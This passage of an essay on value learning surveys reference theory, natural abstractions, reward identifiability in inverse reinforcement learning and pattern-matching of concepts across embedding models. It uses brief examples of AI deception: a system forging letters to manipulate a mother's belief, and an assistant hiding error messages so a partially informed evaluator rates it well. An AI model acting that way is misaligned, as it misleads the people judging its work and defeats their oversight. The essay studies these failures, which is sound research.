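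The second outcome still leaves a problem for value learning. Many things regulate how people use moral words, including sympathy, habit, fear of the neighbours and the interests of the people who run schools. Huckleberry Finn's use of "wrong" had a causal history, for example, but slaveholders shaped much of it. A causal theory has to separate the part of that history that fixes reference from the rest. Boyd tries to do this by requiring that people's opinions become truer over time, but to apply that condition, a learner would need to know which opinions had become truer.

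Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, gave a different reply to Horgan and Timmons. They suggested that moral rightness may be such a distinctive property that both communities' words refer to it, even though neither community uses its word quite accurately. This reply assumes that some properties are better suited than others to be what words refer to, so it doesn't rely on causal history alone. The best-known answer to Newman makes the same assumption.

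### Natural properties

Newman's theorem counts every set of pairs as a relation, but David Lewis argued in the 1980s that properties differ in how natural they are. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, while those that share an unnatural one, such as being either a cherry or a quark, may have nothing in common. Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the definition of any other property in terms of these, the less natural it is. He proposed that a word refers to whatever best combines being natural with fitting how the word is used. Interpreting "cat" as cats or as Putnam's cats\* makes the same sentences true, but cats are a far more natural kind, so on this proposal "cat" refers to cats.

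Lewis answered Putnam's objection that this is just more theory as defenders of causal contact did, by saying that the constraint works whether or not anyone states it. His view is therefore a kind of externalism, and it has the same drawback for a learner, whose word may refer to the natural property even though the learner cannot tell which property that is.

Naturalness probably would not help with human values. A definition of kindness in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long. People also value friendship, fairness, good jokes and the house they grew up in, which have little in common except that people value them. A simpler candidate, such as what people praise, might fit the same text nearly as well, and choosing the more natural candidate could then mean choosing the wrong one. Van Roojen's reply would face a related problem even if it succeeded, because it would attach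 "right" to a distinctive moral property, and people might value something else.

A ranking and its reverse are equally natural, because "worse than" is just "better than" with the two items exchanged. The restriction to natural relations therefore excludes cherries and quarks but not value inversion. To exclude inversion, Lewis would have to rely on the fit with use, which includes what people choose and avoid.

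Philosophers of science have objected to the restriction for a different reason. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, sets two conditions for a structural realist's answer to Newman. It should not rely on the kind of claim that past changes of theory have overturned, since those changes were the reason for trusting only structure, and it should not rely on the interpretation that the realist has given up. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi pointed out in 2006 that scientists once took being green and being hot for natural properties, but both turned out to be mixed collections. Being an electron might turn out to be one too. Somebody who knows only the structure of a relation has no evidence about whether it is natural.

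Neil Dewar argued in *Ramsey Equivalence* (2019) that a Ramsey sentence would not express a theory's structural content even if structural realists were entitled to restrict "there is a relation" to only some relations. If it did, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar finds this test implausible, even with the restriction.

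One moral theory might rank acts using "better than", while another ranks them in the same order using "at least as good as". Each term can be defined from the other, so the theories surely describe the same structure. But if the permitted relations include "better than" and not "at least as good as", the first theory's Ramsey sentence can be true while the second's is false. We could fix this by permitting every relation that can be defined from a permitted one, which would also permit "worse than". But if definitions may mention particular acts, this permits every relation on a finite set of acts, because we can define any such relation by listing its pairs.

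### Laws, founded relations and explanations

Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. In the earlier toy theory, people praise every good act, and the Ramsey sentence was true because F could be the property of being one particular praised act. If the theory instead states that it is a *law* that people praise acts with F, then F can no longer be that property, since people might not have praised that act.

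Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this solution in effect needs the restriction to natural properties that Melia and Saatsi reject. To see why one might think so, let F be the property of being an act that people praise. Then people necessarily praise every act with F, and the amended sentence is true without anything being good, so something still has to exclude this choice of F. Smithson adds that scientists have also revised their claims about necessity. Physicists once thought that Fresnel's equations held for all light, but the equations fail for very intense light. Someone who knew only a theory's structure and its observations also could not tell which of its regularities were laws.

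James Ladyman and Steven French questioned the assumption that a relation is nothing more than the set of pairs it holds between. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman’s Objection*, illustrate this with "taller than" and "neither shorter than nor the same height as". These hold between the same pairs, so they have the same extension, but arguably they differ in intension, or roughly, in what the relation is. This matters for values because "good" and "praised" could apply to all the same acts in a corpus and still be different properties. But treating relations as intensional doesn't by itself answer Newman, because his relation between events whose names come from different alphabets also has an intension, and he constructed it to have whatever extension he needed.

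Bueno and Meier therefore return to Carnap's founded relations, the ones people can experience. Carnap treated "founded" as a concept of logic, but they do not. In their view, scientists specify what a theory is about, such as particles, genes or markets, when they apply it, and the claim that the structure is there is then no longer trivial. They accept that this gives up pure structuralism, which they think nobody working on actual theories ever held. A developer could follow their advice by telling a system that the relation to learn is what people prefer after reflection, and that it holds between actual outcomes. This would work well for a system that already understands "prefer", "reflection" and "outcome", but a system that learned those words from text alone would receive the instruction as another string.

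Smithson's own solution requires less. Structural realists who, like Worrall, argue from the success of science already believe in relations that *explain* the observations, and Newman's arbitrary relations explain nothing. Smithson proposes adding to the Ramsey sentence that the relations explain the observations, with "explain" keeping its ordinary meaning. This goes beyond structure, but he thinks structural realists were committed to it from the start.

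Of these restrictions, this one suits a text-trained learner best, because something caused people to write what they wrote, and the learner could look for the relation that explains it. A ranking that put theft at the top, obtained by matching acts to numbers, would not explain why people lock their doors and write angry letters about burglars. But preferences are only part of the explanation for a text. People also write to impress, to sell things, or to meet a deadline. The best explanation of the corpus would include human values among many other causes, and the learner would still have to work out which part of that explanation the word "values" describes.

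### Natural abstractions

In AI alignment, the closest counterpart to Lewis's proposal is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth proposed in 2020 and 2021 that for most physical systems, a small summary contains nearly everything that matters far away, as temperature and pressure do for a box of gas; that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind; and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If all three claims are true, a capable model will have a concept of a tree much like ours, because the structure of the world makes that concept efficient. Unlike Lewis's naturalness, which settles what a word refers to without helping the speaker find it, Wentworth's hypothesis is about what learners will find.

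Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a result about when two learners must agree. Suppose we toss one biased coin many times and call the first half of the tosses X and the second half Y. Once we know the coin's bias, knowing X doesn't help us predict Y. We can also estimate the bias very closely from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both of these properties a natural latent.

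The exact version of the proof is short. Suppose that X and Y are independent once we know a variable Λ. Suppose too that either half alone determines another variable M, so that

M = *f*(X) = *g*(Y).

Given Λ, *f*(X) and *g*(Y) are independent, because X and Y are. But they are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither can vary. So Λ determines M. If Λ and M are both natural latents, the same argument shows that M also determines Λ.

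Two learners who have each found a natural latent have therefore found the same variable, up to a relabelling of its values. This is a strong result about concepts because it excludes the scrambled alternatives that Newman's theorem allows, but it is not quite enough for values. If a natural latent sorts acts into good and bad, the variable with the two labels exchanged has the same two features. The theorem cannot distinguish the two variables because it depends only on the information a variable carries, and both carry the same information.

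Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They found that the theorems available at the time did not support several of its central claims, including the claim that different learners would converge. They also found that the theory largely left out how much computation the summaries require, and they thought the programme had too few experiments. In a published conversation with Wentworth in 2024, Martín Soto raised a more philosophical doubt, arguing that which abstractions are natural depends on the observer. A summary keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops the rest, and an observer with different interests or senses might need different information.

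Human values could fail to be natural abstractions even if trees are. Some facts about what people want show up in many places, from the design of door handles to the price of painkillers, so a learner could recover them from many separate parts of the evidence. Other values may affect only a few decisions in a lifetime, or may have left conflicting traces because people disagree. The theorem would not cover those. Wentworth pointed out in 2020 that if developers train a system on people's labels, a model of how people produce labels can fit the data better than a concept of human values does. The system could then learn the wrong concept even if both are natural abstractions.

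### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that people's values are about things in their own models of the world, and that they usually can't observe these things directly. A mother whose son lives abroad wants him to be happy, not just to get cheerful letters from him or even to believe that he is happy. In Wentworth's terms, her utility is a function *u*(X), where X is a set of hidden variables in her model, such as her son's happiness. The problem is to say which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to X.

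A system that gets this wrong can do damage while scoring well. If its target is the mother's *estimate* of her son's happiness, it can succeed by forging the letters. The raters' marks have the same weakness because they are also estimates. The son's happiness and the mother's belief about it may match in every text the system has read, but they stop matching when the system becomes able to change one without the other.

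Sometimes the thing a person cares about doesn't exist. A man may want his grandfather's ghost to be at peace. If there are no ghosts, neither causal history nor naturalness can supply a referent for "my grandfather's ghost", and a system trying to help him has to decide what would count as helping. He might want to keep his family's customs, or he might drop the wish if he stopped believing in ghosts. More ordinary cases are common, since people care about things like honour and free will and may hold partly false beliefs about them.

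Natural abstractions would solve part of the problem. If a model's concept of happiness is close to the mother's, her wish can refer to something in the model. The developers would still have to find that concept among the model's others and make the system act on it rather than on a similar one, such as seeming happy. They would also need to know which of the two the mother wants. She may not have said in her letters, because she has never had to choose. If someone offered her a drug that would make her certain of her son's happiness whatever happened to him, her refusal would help show that she wants him to be happy, not just to seem so.

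## How far choices determine values

When the mother refuses the drug, her choice shows something about her values that she never put in a letter. Researchers who want to learn values from behaviour hope that choices will often do this. Even if every question about reference had an answer, the system would still have to work out what a person values. Its words and internal states could be about the right things, it could tell a happy son from one who only seems happy, and it could observe everything the person does, but quite different values can lead to exactly the same choices.

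The standard form of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. The setting has states, actions available to the agent in each state, and probabilities that each action will lead to particular states. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. In the simplest version, the observer knows everything except the rewards and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal.

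Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. So nothing a person does can rule out the hypothesis that she doesn't care about anything.

### When two reward functions are equivalent

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each kind of data as a function *f* that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. If *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that kind of data, because no amount of the data can tell them apart. A learner can at best find the class of reward functions equivalent to the true one. This class is the residual ambiguity, the set of value hypotheses that fit all the available data equally well.

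Some of this ambiguity may not matter. Let *g* be the function that takes a reward function and returns the policy a system would follow under it. The data are enough to determine the policy if *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂) whenever *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂). A learner can then work out which policy to follow without identifying the correct reward function.

Amin and Singh use a stricter standard, on which two reward functions are equivalent only if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. They let the reward depend only on the state the agent arrives in. Under that condition, the only functions equivalent to R are those of the form

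αR + *c*, with α greater than zero.

For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3. Utility scales can be shifted and rescaled in the same way.

Adding a constant is harmless here because Amin and Singh's agents go on acting forever. If the agent can bring a task to an end, the constant can change its best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the agent gains one point per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal.

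Another change, called potential shaping, is less obvious. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. We choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward for going from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* with

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose a woman can be at home or in the park, and each hour she decides where to spend the next one. On one hypothesis, every hour in the park is worth 1 to her and every hour at home is worth 0. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 0 at home and 4 in the park.

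| Move | R | Added by shaping | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to park | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Park to park | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Park to home | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Under R she enjoys the park, while under R′ she loves arriving, dislikes every hour she stays, and hates leaving even more. Yet both functions lead to the same decisions. If she starts at home, going to the park and staying there is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 under R and 3 − 1/2 − 1/4 − … = 2 under R′, and staying at home is worth 0 under both. If she starts in the park, staying there is worth 2 under R and going home for good is worth 0. Under R′ staying is worth −2 and going home for good is worth −4, so staying is still better by 2.

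The general proof only needs addition. Over a whole history *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, shaping adds

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀), so every plan with the same starting point gains or loses the same amount. We can infer from her choices which plans she prefers, but not which moments in a plan she values.

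### What comparisons reveal

Developers of language models rarely see a person's whole policy. They usually ask raters to compare two answers, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the reward. If A has a reward of 2 and B has 1, the difference is 1 and the rater chooses A with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. If A has 12 and B has 11, the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73 per cent. More comparisons of this kind would never show which pair of numbers is right.

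Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 does make a difference, because the formula then predicts that the rater chooses A about 88 per cent of the time. The rater's inconsistency therefore shows how much better she thinks A is. A rater who never wavered would choose A every time, whether it was slightly better or vastly better. But this works only if we know how erratic she is. If she is twice as erratic as the formula assumes, rewards of 4 and 2 also produce a 73 per cent preference, and we again can't determine the scale of the rewards from her choices.

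Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about rewards, even when the data are unlimited. In every case, this includes the rewards for moves that can never happen.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an agent that chooses better actions more often | Shaping, and shifts of reward among the chance results of an action that keep their average the same |
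| Errorless choices between gambles over whole histories | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Comparisons of whole histories, with errors that follow the formula | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with errors that follow the formula | Nothing |

Comparing fragments can even determine the constant, because fragments may have different lengths and one of them may be empty. The formula predicts that a rater prefers a single event worth 2 to nothing 88 per cent of the time, and a single event worth 12 to nothing more than 99.999 per cent of the time. A rater can compare two answers, but it isn't obvious how to ask her to choose between an answer and nothing, because "nothing" could mean several things to her.

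The formula also rests on the assumption that people judge a stretch of behaviour by adding up the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues doubt this, giving the example of two short clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip includes any damage, so the first has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

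Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip of behavior by its regret, meaning how far the choices in it fall short of the best ones available. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind always determine which policies are optimal. Preferences based on summed rewards don't always do so. Suppose someone can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. She should gamble if the prize is worth 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average, but not if it is worth 9, which makes the gamble worth −0.5. An errorless rater who judges by summed rewards ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the rankings don't show whether she should gamble. A rater who judges by regret ranks the gamble above the safe option if the prize is worth 11 and below it if the prize is worth 9, whether the gamble was won or lost.

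Knox and colleagues also tested the two models on people. Participants learned a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move along an empty road lost a point or two. They then compared clips of play. The regret model predicted their preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better play. This is good evidence against the summed-reward model, at least for this game. But Knox and colleagues could check the results only because they had set the rewards themselves, and nobody has a comparable standard for people's real values.

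### What extra observations add

An observer who can choose the environment can learn much more. Amin and Singh use a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent might care only about *x*, or it might also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, that is on the way. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* whenever *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, the observer learns that *y* matters to it and roughly how much.

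Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can create any environment and the agent cares about something, only the constant and the scale remain undetermined. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, then repeatedly pairing up the winners (or losers). The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and gambling between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. This method gave tea a value of 0.6 on the scale from water to coffee. Each choice halves the range in which the value can lie, so ten choices locate it to within about a thousandth. One environment can test every state at once, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

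Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add known rewards for particular tasks to the unknown rewards a person brings to all of them. A driver, for example, has a known reason to park and unknown standards of courtesy. The observer can see how large the known rewards must be to outweigh the unknown ones, which determines the scale of the unknown rewards and leaves only an additive constant undetermined.

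*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that has some chance of choosing any action but chooses better ones more often. It proves that for any function *v* that gives each state a value, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes *v* the true value of each state. The policy therefore gives no information about *v*. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state. Changing *v* changes the reward by potential shaping.

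Cao and colleagues then prove that the policies of two agents with the same rewards are enough to determine those rewards up to a constant, if the agents have different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. For example, suppose the woman in the park becomes more patient and γ rises to 0.9. Under R, going to the park and staying there is now worth 10, so she should still go. Under R′, it is worth 3 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −6, so she should stay at home. R and R′ led to the same choices before only because the shaping used her old discount factor.

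These results show that choices can determine a great deal, but they require putting a person into arbitrary environments, which nobody can do, and they assume that her rewards stay the same from one to the next. A learned reward function can also transfer badly to a new environment. Suppose a path leads to a lake or a café with equal chances, and a woman always takes it. Rewards of 1 for each place explain this, but so do 3 for the lake and −1 for the café, because the average is 1 either way. If someone then builds a bridge straight to the café, the two hypotheses give different predictions about whether she will cross it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if some actions lead to their results with different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give those actions any average reward. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching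 rewards to actions instead of their results, but people often care about results.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

A rater who compares two pieces of work may not know everything that went into them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) first consider a rater who sees the whole of every history. If she chooses by the usual formula, her comparisons determine the total reward of each history up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy. If she sees only part of each history, she has to judge by what she believes happened. Lang and colleagues assume that her judgment then follows the average reward over all the histories she thinks possible.

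One of their examples is a software assistant that installs a program and can hide the error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two histories are equally likely, and she values the one without hiding at 6 and the one with it at 2. Her comparisons reveal only the average, 4. Values of 0 and 8 would give the same average, as would −92 and 100, but both pairs rank hiding errors above not hiding them, the reverse of her true preference.

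Their theorem describes exactly what stays open. If G gives the true total for each history, another function fits all the evaluator's comparisons if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Whatever the evaluator observes, G′ must average to zero over the histories she then thinks possible. It must also be a total that some reward function could produce. The second condition sometimes rules out everything except G′ = 0. In another of their examples, the evaluator also misses part of what happens, but her comparisons still determine the totals up to a constant. Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing any decision, whereas a nonzero G′ can change which policy is best.

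The theorem assumes we know exactly what the evaluator believes, but Lang and colleagues show that when G′ can only be zero, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the learned totals. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three.

### Mistakes or different values

All these results assume that the observer knows how a person's rewards lead to her choices, whether she chooses perfectly or makes errors that follow a formula. Real people procrastinate, misjudge risks and pay more for wine after hearing a large number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think no realistic model of behaviour will ever be completely accurate. The natural remedy is to learn both the person's habits of choice and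 her rewards from the same data.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't infer a person's values from her choices without further assumptions. The paper describes a person by a pair (*p*, R), where R is her reward function and *p* is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy *p*(R).

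Any reward function fits any policy. We can simply choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Such planners look like cheating, but a much more orderly one causes the same trouble. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative:

(−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R).

Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(−(−R)) = *p*(R).

If *p* is perfectly rational, −*p* is perfectly anti-rational and always does the worst thing by its own standards. Suppose a woman returns every wallet she finds. She may value honesty and act on it, or she may value theft and fail at it every time. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior in every environment, so Amin and Singh's experiments would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be.

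Scientists usually prefer the simpler hypothesis in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two instructions that reverse signs turns a program for (*p*, R) into one for (−*p*, −R), and the same two instructions convert a program for (−*p*, −R) into one for (*p*, R). The two hypotheses are therefore almost equally simple, however complicated the woman is.

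A preference for simplicity may even favour a hypothesis that nobody would accept. One such hypothesis pairs a reward of 1 for whatever a person actually does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A short program can work out her behaviour from any pair that fits it, then build this pair from the behaviour. This pair is therefore at most slightly longer to describe than the shortest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a description people would find reasonable is much longer, because it has to record each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine.

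This measure depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that gives the right pair the shortest possible description only by already knowing which pair was right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Nor would requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complicated, because reversing both signs doesn't change their relative complexity.

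The anti-rational woman seems absurd. To fail so reliably, she would have to work out the most honest thing to do each time and then do it, and it is hard to see in what sense she values theft. This is a good reason to reject the exact inversion, but it depends on a claim about what it means to value something, which watching her would not establish. It also doesn't help with more ordinary cases. A man who keeps smoking after promising to give up may want to stop but lack the willpower, or he may want to smoke and have promised just to please his wife.

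Two perfectly rational people can also behave alike and want opposite things. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in. If she wants the money, she has presumably worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she may have judged from his manner that he has the unlikely hand. One could try to tell which she wants by checking whether her reasoning uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, but that requires knowing which states in her brain stand for the cards, which is again a question about reference.

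### What people write about their mistakes

Text may provide evidence about values that choices leave out, because people often write about what they regret. The smoker may write in his diary that he hates the habit. Even if the reference of every word is settled, so that "hate" means hatred and the habit is smoking, that alone doesn't establish whether what he wrote is true.

Writing is behaviour too, so a planner and a reward function have to account for it as they do for any other action. Suppose a man buys a car and writes in his diary that he regrets it. On the usual hypothesis, he dislikes the car and wants to be honest about it. On the inverted hypothesis, he likes the car and wants to say so, but he fails at this, as he does at everything he tries, and writes the opposite. Both hypotheses predict every word of the diary entry, and both would predict his answer if someone asked whether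 he had been sincere.

A learner therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that people's statements about their regrets are usually accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They argue that people must share some of them, because people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. For example, if someone pays more for wine because of an irrelevant number, nearly everyone considers it a mistake rather than evidence that the person loves large numbers.

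Text is full of these judgments, so a learner can discover which assumptions people make. It must still adopt those assumptions itself, because the fact that people make them is only another fact about people. But once it accepts that people usually know what they regret, millions of diaries, apologies and advice columns become evidence about values, much as one short bilingual text would make the whole encyclopaedia in Linear A readable. Choices can then provide evidence too. If a man who says he wants to stop smoking also avoids shops that sell cigarettes and pays for treatment, the simplest explanation consistent with what he says is that he wants to stop.

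The assumption has to be more detailed than this to be safe. People say they love presents they dislike, and job applicants say they regret working too hard. A learner could ask others which of these statements to believe, but their answers would be more statements of the same kind. Psychologists have also found that the order of questions can change what people say they value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one can't simply use a person's own view of her rationality, because that view depends on her history and on how the question is asked. Written regrets can rule out a general inversion with very little help from added assumptions, but they are much less decisive about whether a particular habit is a weakness or a preference.

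### The resemblance to Newman's objection

Newman showed that some relation with a given structure exists on any large enough set. Armstrong and Mindermann's first result has the same form, since for any reward function and any policy, some planner leads from the first to the second. Both claims are nearly empty because they allow so many relations and planners, including a relation defined by listing its pairs and a planner defined by writing down the behaviour it has to produce. Restricting the relations or planners doesn't solve the problem in either case. A restriction to natural relations doesn't exclude the reverse of a ranking. Similarly, a restriction to orderly planners excludes those that ignore the reward, but not the one that reverses it.

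Newman's physicist knows a pattern but not which relation has it, whereas someone observing choices knows exactly which acts and outcomes are involved but not a cause behind them. Solving the problem of reference would therefore not solve the problem of inferring values from choices. Inverting a network of moral words changes what "good" applies to, but supposing that a man likes the car he complains about doesn't change the meaning of any word.

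An observer can also learn far more about values from choices than from a purely structural description. If the observer knows the planner, watching the agent in more environments can determine the reward function up to an added constant and a unit of measurement. Unlimited observation can fail to distinguish a set of values from its opposite only when the planner is also unknown.

The two hypotheses agree only while each reward function is paired with its own planner. Someone who only wants to predict what the woman with the wallets will do can use either hypothesis. But a system that acts on her behalf combines the reward function with its own competent planner, so whether it returns the wallets or keeps them depends on which reward function it uses.

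## Evidence on whether concepts can be matched by pattern alone

No experiment can rule out Putnam's permutations, which exist for any set of words. A learner that compares two existing patterns, such as one among words and one among pictures, has a narrower problem, because there is a right answer about which word goes with which picture. If human concepts form an irregular enough pattern, only one pairing will fit, and the learner can find it without being given any example pairs. Several pairings will fit equally well if the pattern is too regular. Researchers have tried matching by pattern alone with colours, objects and whole sentences, but hardly at all with values.

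### Matching by distances

An embedding model turns each word, sentence or picture into a vector, usually placing similar things close together. The coordinates mean nothing on their own, since repeating the same training from a different random starting point changes them but leaves the distances between vectors much the same. So researchers usually compare two models by comparing the distances within each.

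Suppose a model of pictures places a cat and a dog 1 apart, the dog and a lorry 2 apart, and the cat and the lorry 3 apart. A model of an unknown language has three words, with *p* and *q* 1 apart, *q* and *r* 2 apart, and *p* and *r* 3 apart. A match π gives each picture a word, and we can score it by how badly the distances disagree:

cost(π) = Σ (d(*i*, *j*) − d′(π(*i*), π(*j*)))².

The sum covers every pair of pictures *i* and *j*, d is the distance between pictures, and d′ is the distance between words. Finding the match with the smallest sum is a case of the quadratic assignment problem, which is hard in general because one can't judge any word by itself. Whether *p* suits the cat depends on which word the dog has.

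| Words for cat, dog, lorry | Cost with distances 1, 2, 3 | Cost with distances 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r* | 0 | 0 |
| *q*, *p*, *r* | 2 | 0 |
| *r*, *q*, *p* | 2 | 2 |
| *q*, *r*, *p* | 6 | 2 |
| *r*, *p*, *q* | 6 | 2 |
| *p*, *r*, *q* | 8 | 2 |

With distances of 1, 2 and 3, only one way of pairing words with things matches every distance. If the lorry is 2 away from both animals, and *r* is 2 away from both other words, the cat and the dog can swap words and the distances will still match, so no search can determine which word belongs to which animal.

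Distances in two real models never agree exactly. If the lorry were 2 from the dog and 2.1 from the cat, the structure would be rigid, but swapping the two words would give a total squared difference of only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. A small error in either model could then give the wrong match a lower total than the right one. Rigidity is therefore a matter of degree for a learner with imperfect data.

Since the researcher chooses the relation in advance, a cheap match is not the empty kind of result that Newman complained about.

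### Colours and compass directions

Colour is the traditional test case, since philosophers have long wondered whether one person's red could be another's green while both use the words in the same way. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared the distances among colour words in text-trained models with the distances among the colours as people perceive them. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. But the researchers already knew which word went with which colour, so their result shows that the patterns are similar but doesn't show that anyone could work out the pairing from the patterns alone.

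Genji Kawakita and colleagues later collected people's judgments of how similar 93 colours are to each other. They matched one group with normal colour vision to another using only the pattern of these judgments, without colour labels, and the colours paired up correctly. The same method failed to match people with normal colour vision to colour-blind people. In 2024 Kawakita and colleagues matched GPT-4's judgments to those of people with normal colour vision very well, and GPT-3.5's less well. GPT-4 may have learned from images too, so this is not a clean test of learning from text. The human results matter more here because they suggest that the space of colours is too asymmetric for red and green to be swapped without changing the pattern.

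In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) wrote out small grids as text, gave a language model examples of what some direction words meant in the grid, and asked about a direction word that was not in the examples. The largest version of GPT-3 often got it right. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the grids, so that every direction word referred to a new direction but kept its relations to the others. GPT-3 could still do the task, although its training text is very unlikely to have described such worlds. It did much worse when they assigned words to directions at random.

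We would expect roughly this result from a system that has learned the directions up to isomorphism. The four compass points form a square, which has 8 symmetries. An example of north leaves two possible symmetries, because east and west can still be swapped. Adding an example of east leaves only one. GPT-3 could infer the remaining directions from the pattern, but it needed the examples to start, and the rotated grids show that it could map the same pattern onto the world in more than one way.

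### Translating between models of text

The most accurate matches so far are between two text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has stolen a database of sentence vectors made by an unknown model and wants to convert them into the vectors of a model she can use. She has no sentence that both models have encoded. The paper's program, vec2vec, learned from a million passages for each model, all questions or Wikipedia text, with no passage in both sets.

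The program maps each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. Training penalises it in four ways:

- when a second network can tell converted vectors from genuine ones;
- when a vector sent to the other model and back does not return to its starting point;
- when a vector sent into the shared space and back to its own model changes;
- when the similarities among a batch of vectors do not survive conversion.

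The main test was whether each converted vector was closer to the other model's vector for the same passage than to its vectors for 8,191 other passages. It was 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Jha and colleagues also tried comparing the vectors without converting them. This never worked for models built on different base networks, and neither did standard matching algorithms, even when given all the right answers in shuffled order. But three of the models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their unconverted vectors scored 99 or 100 per cent. Their coordinates already agreed, so those pairs are no evidence that concepts can be matched by pattern alone. The remaining pairs do provide evidence, and their scores with converted vectors still range from 82 to 100 per cent.

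Accuracy depended on the kind of text. It stayed high on tweets for most pairs but fell to 1 per cent on hospital records for one pair. A map learned from one part of the language may not work in another, which matters if moral questions make up a small part of a corpus.

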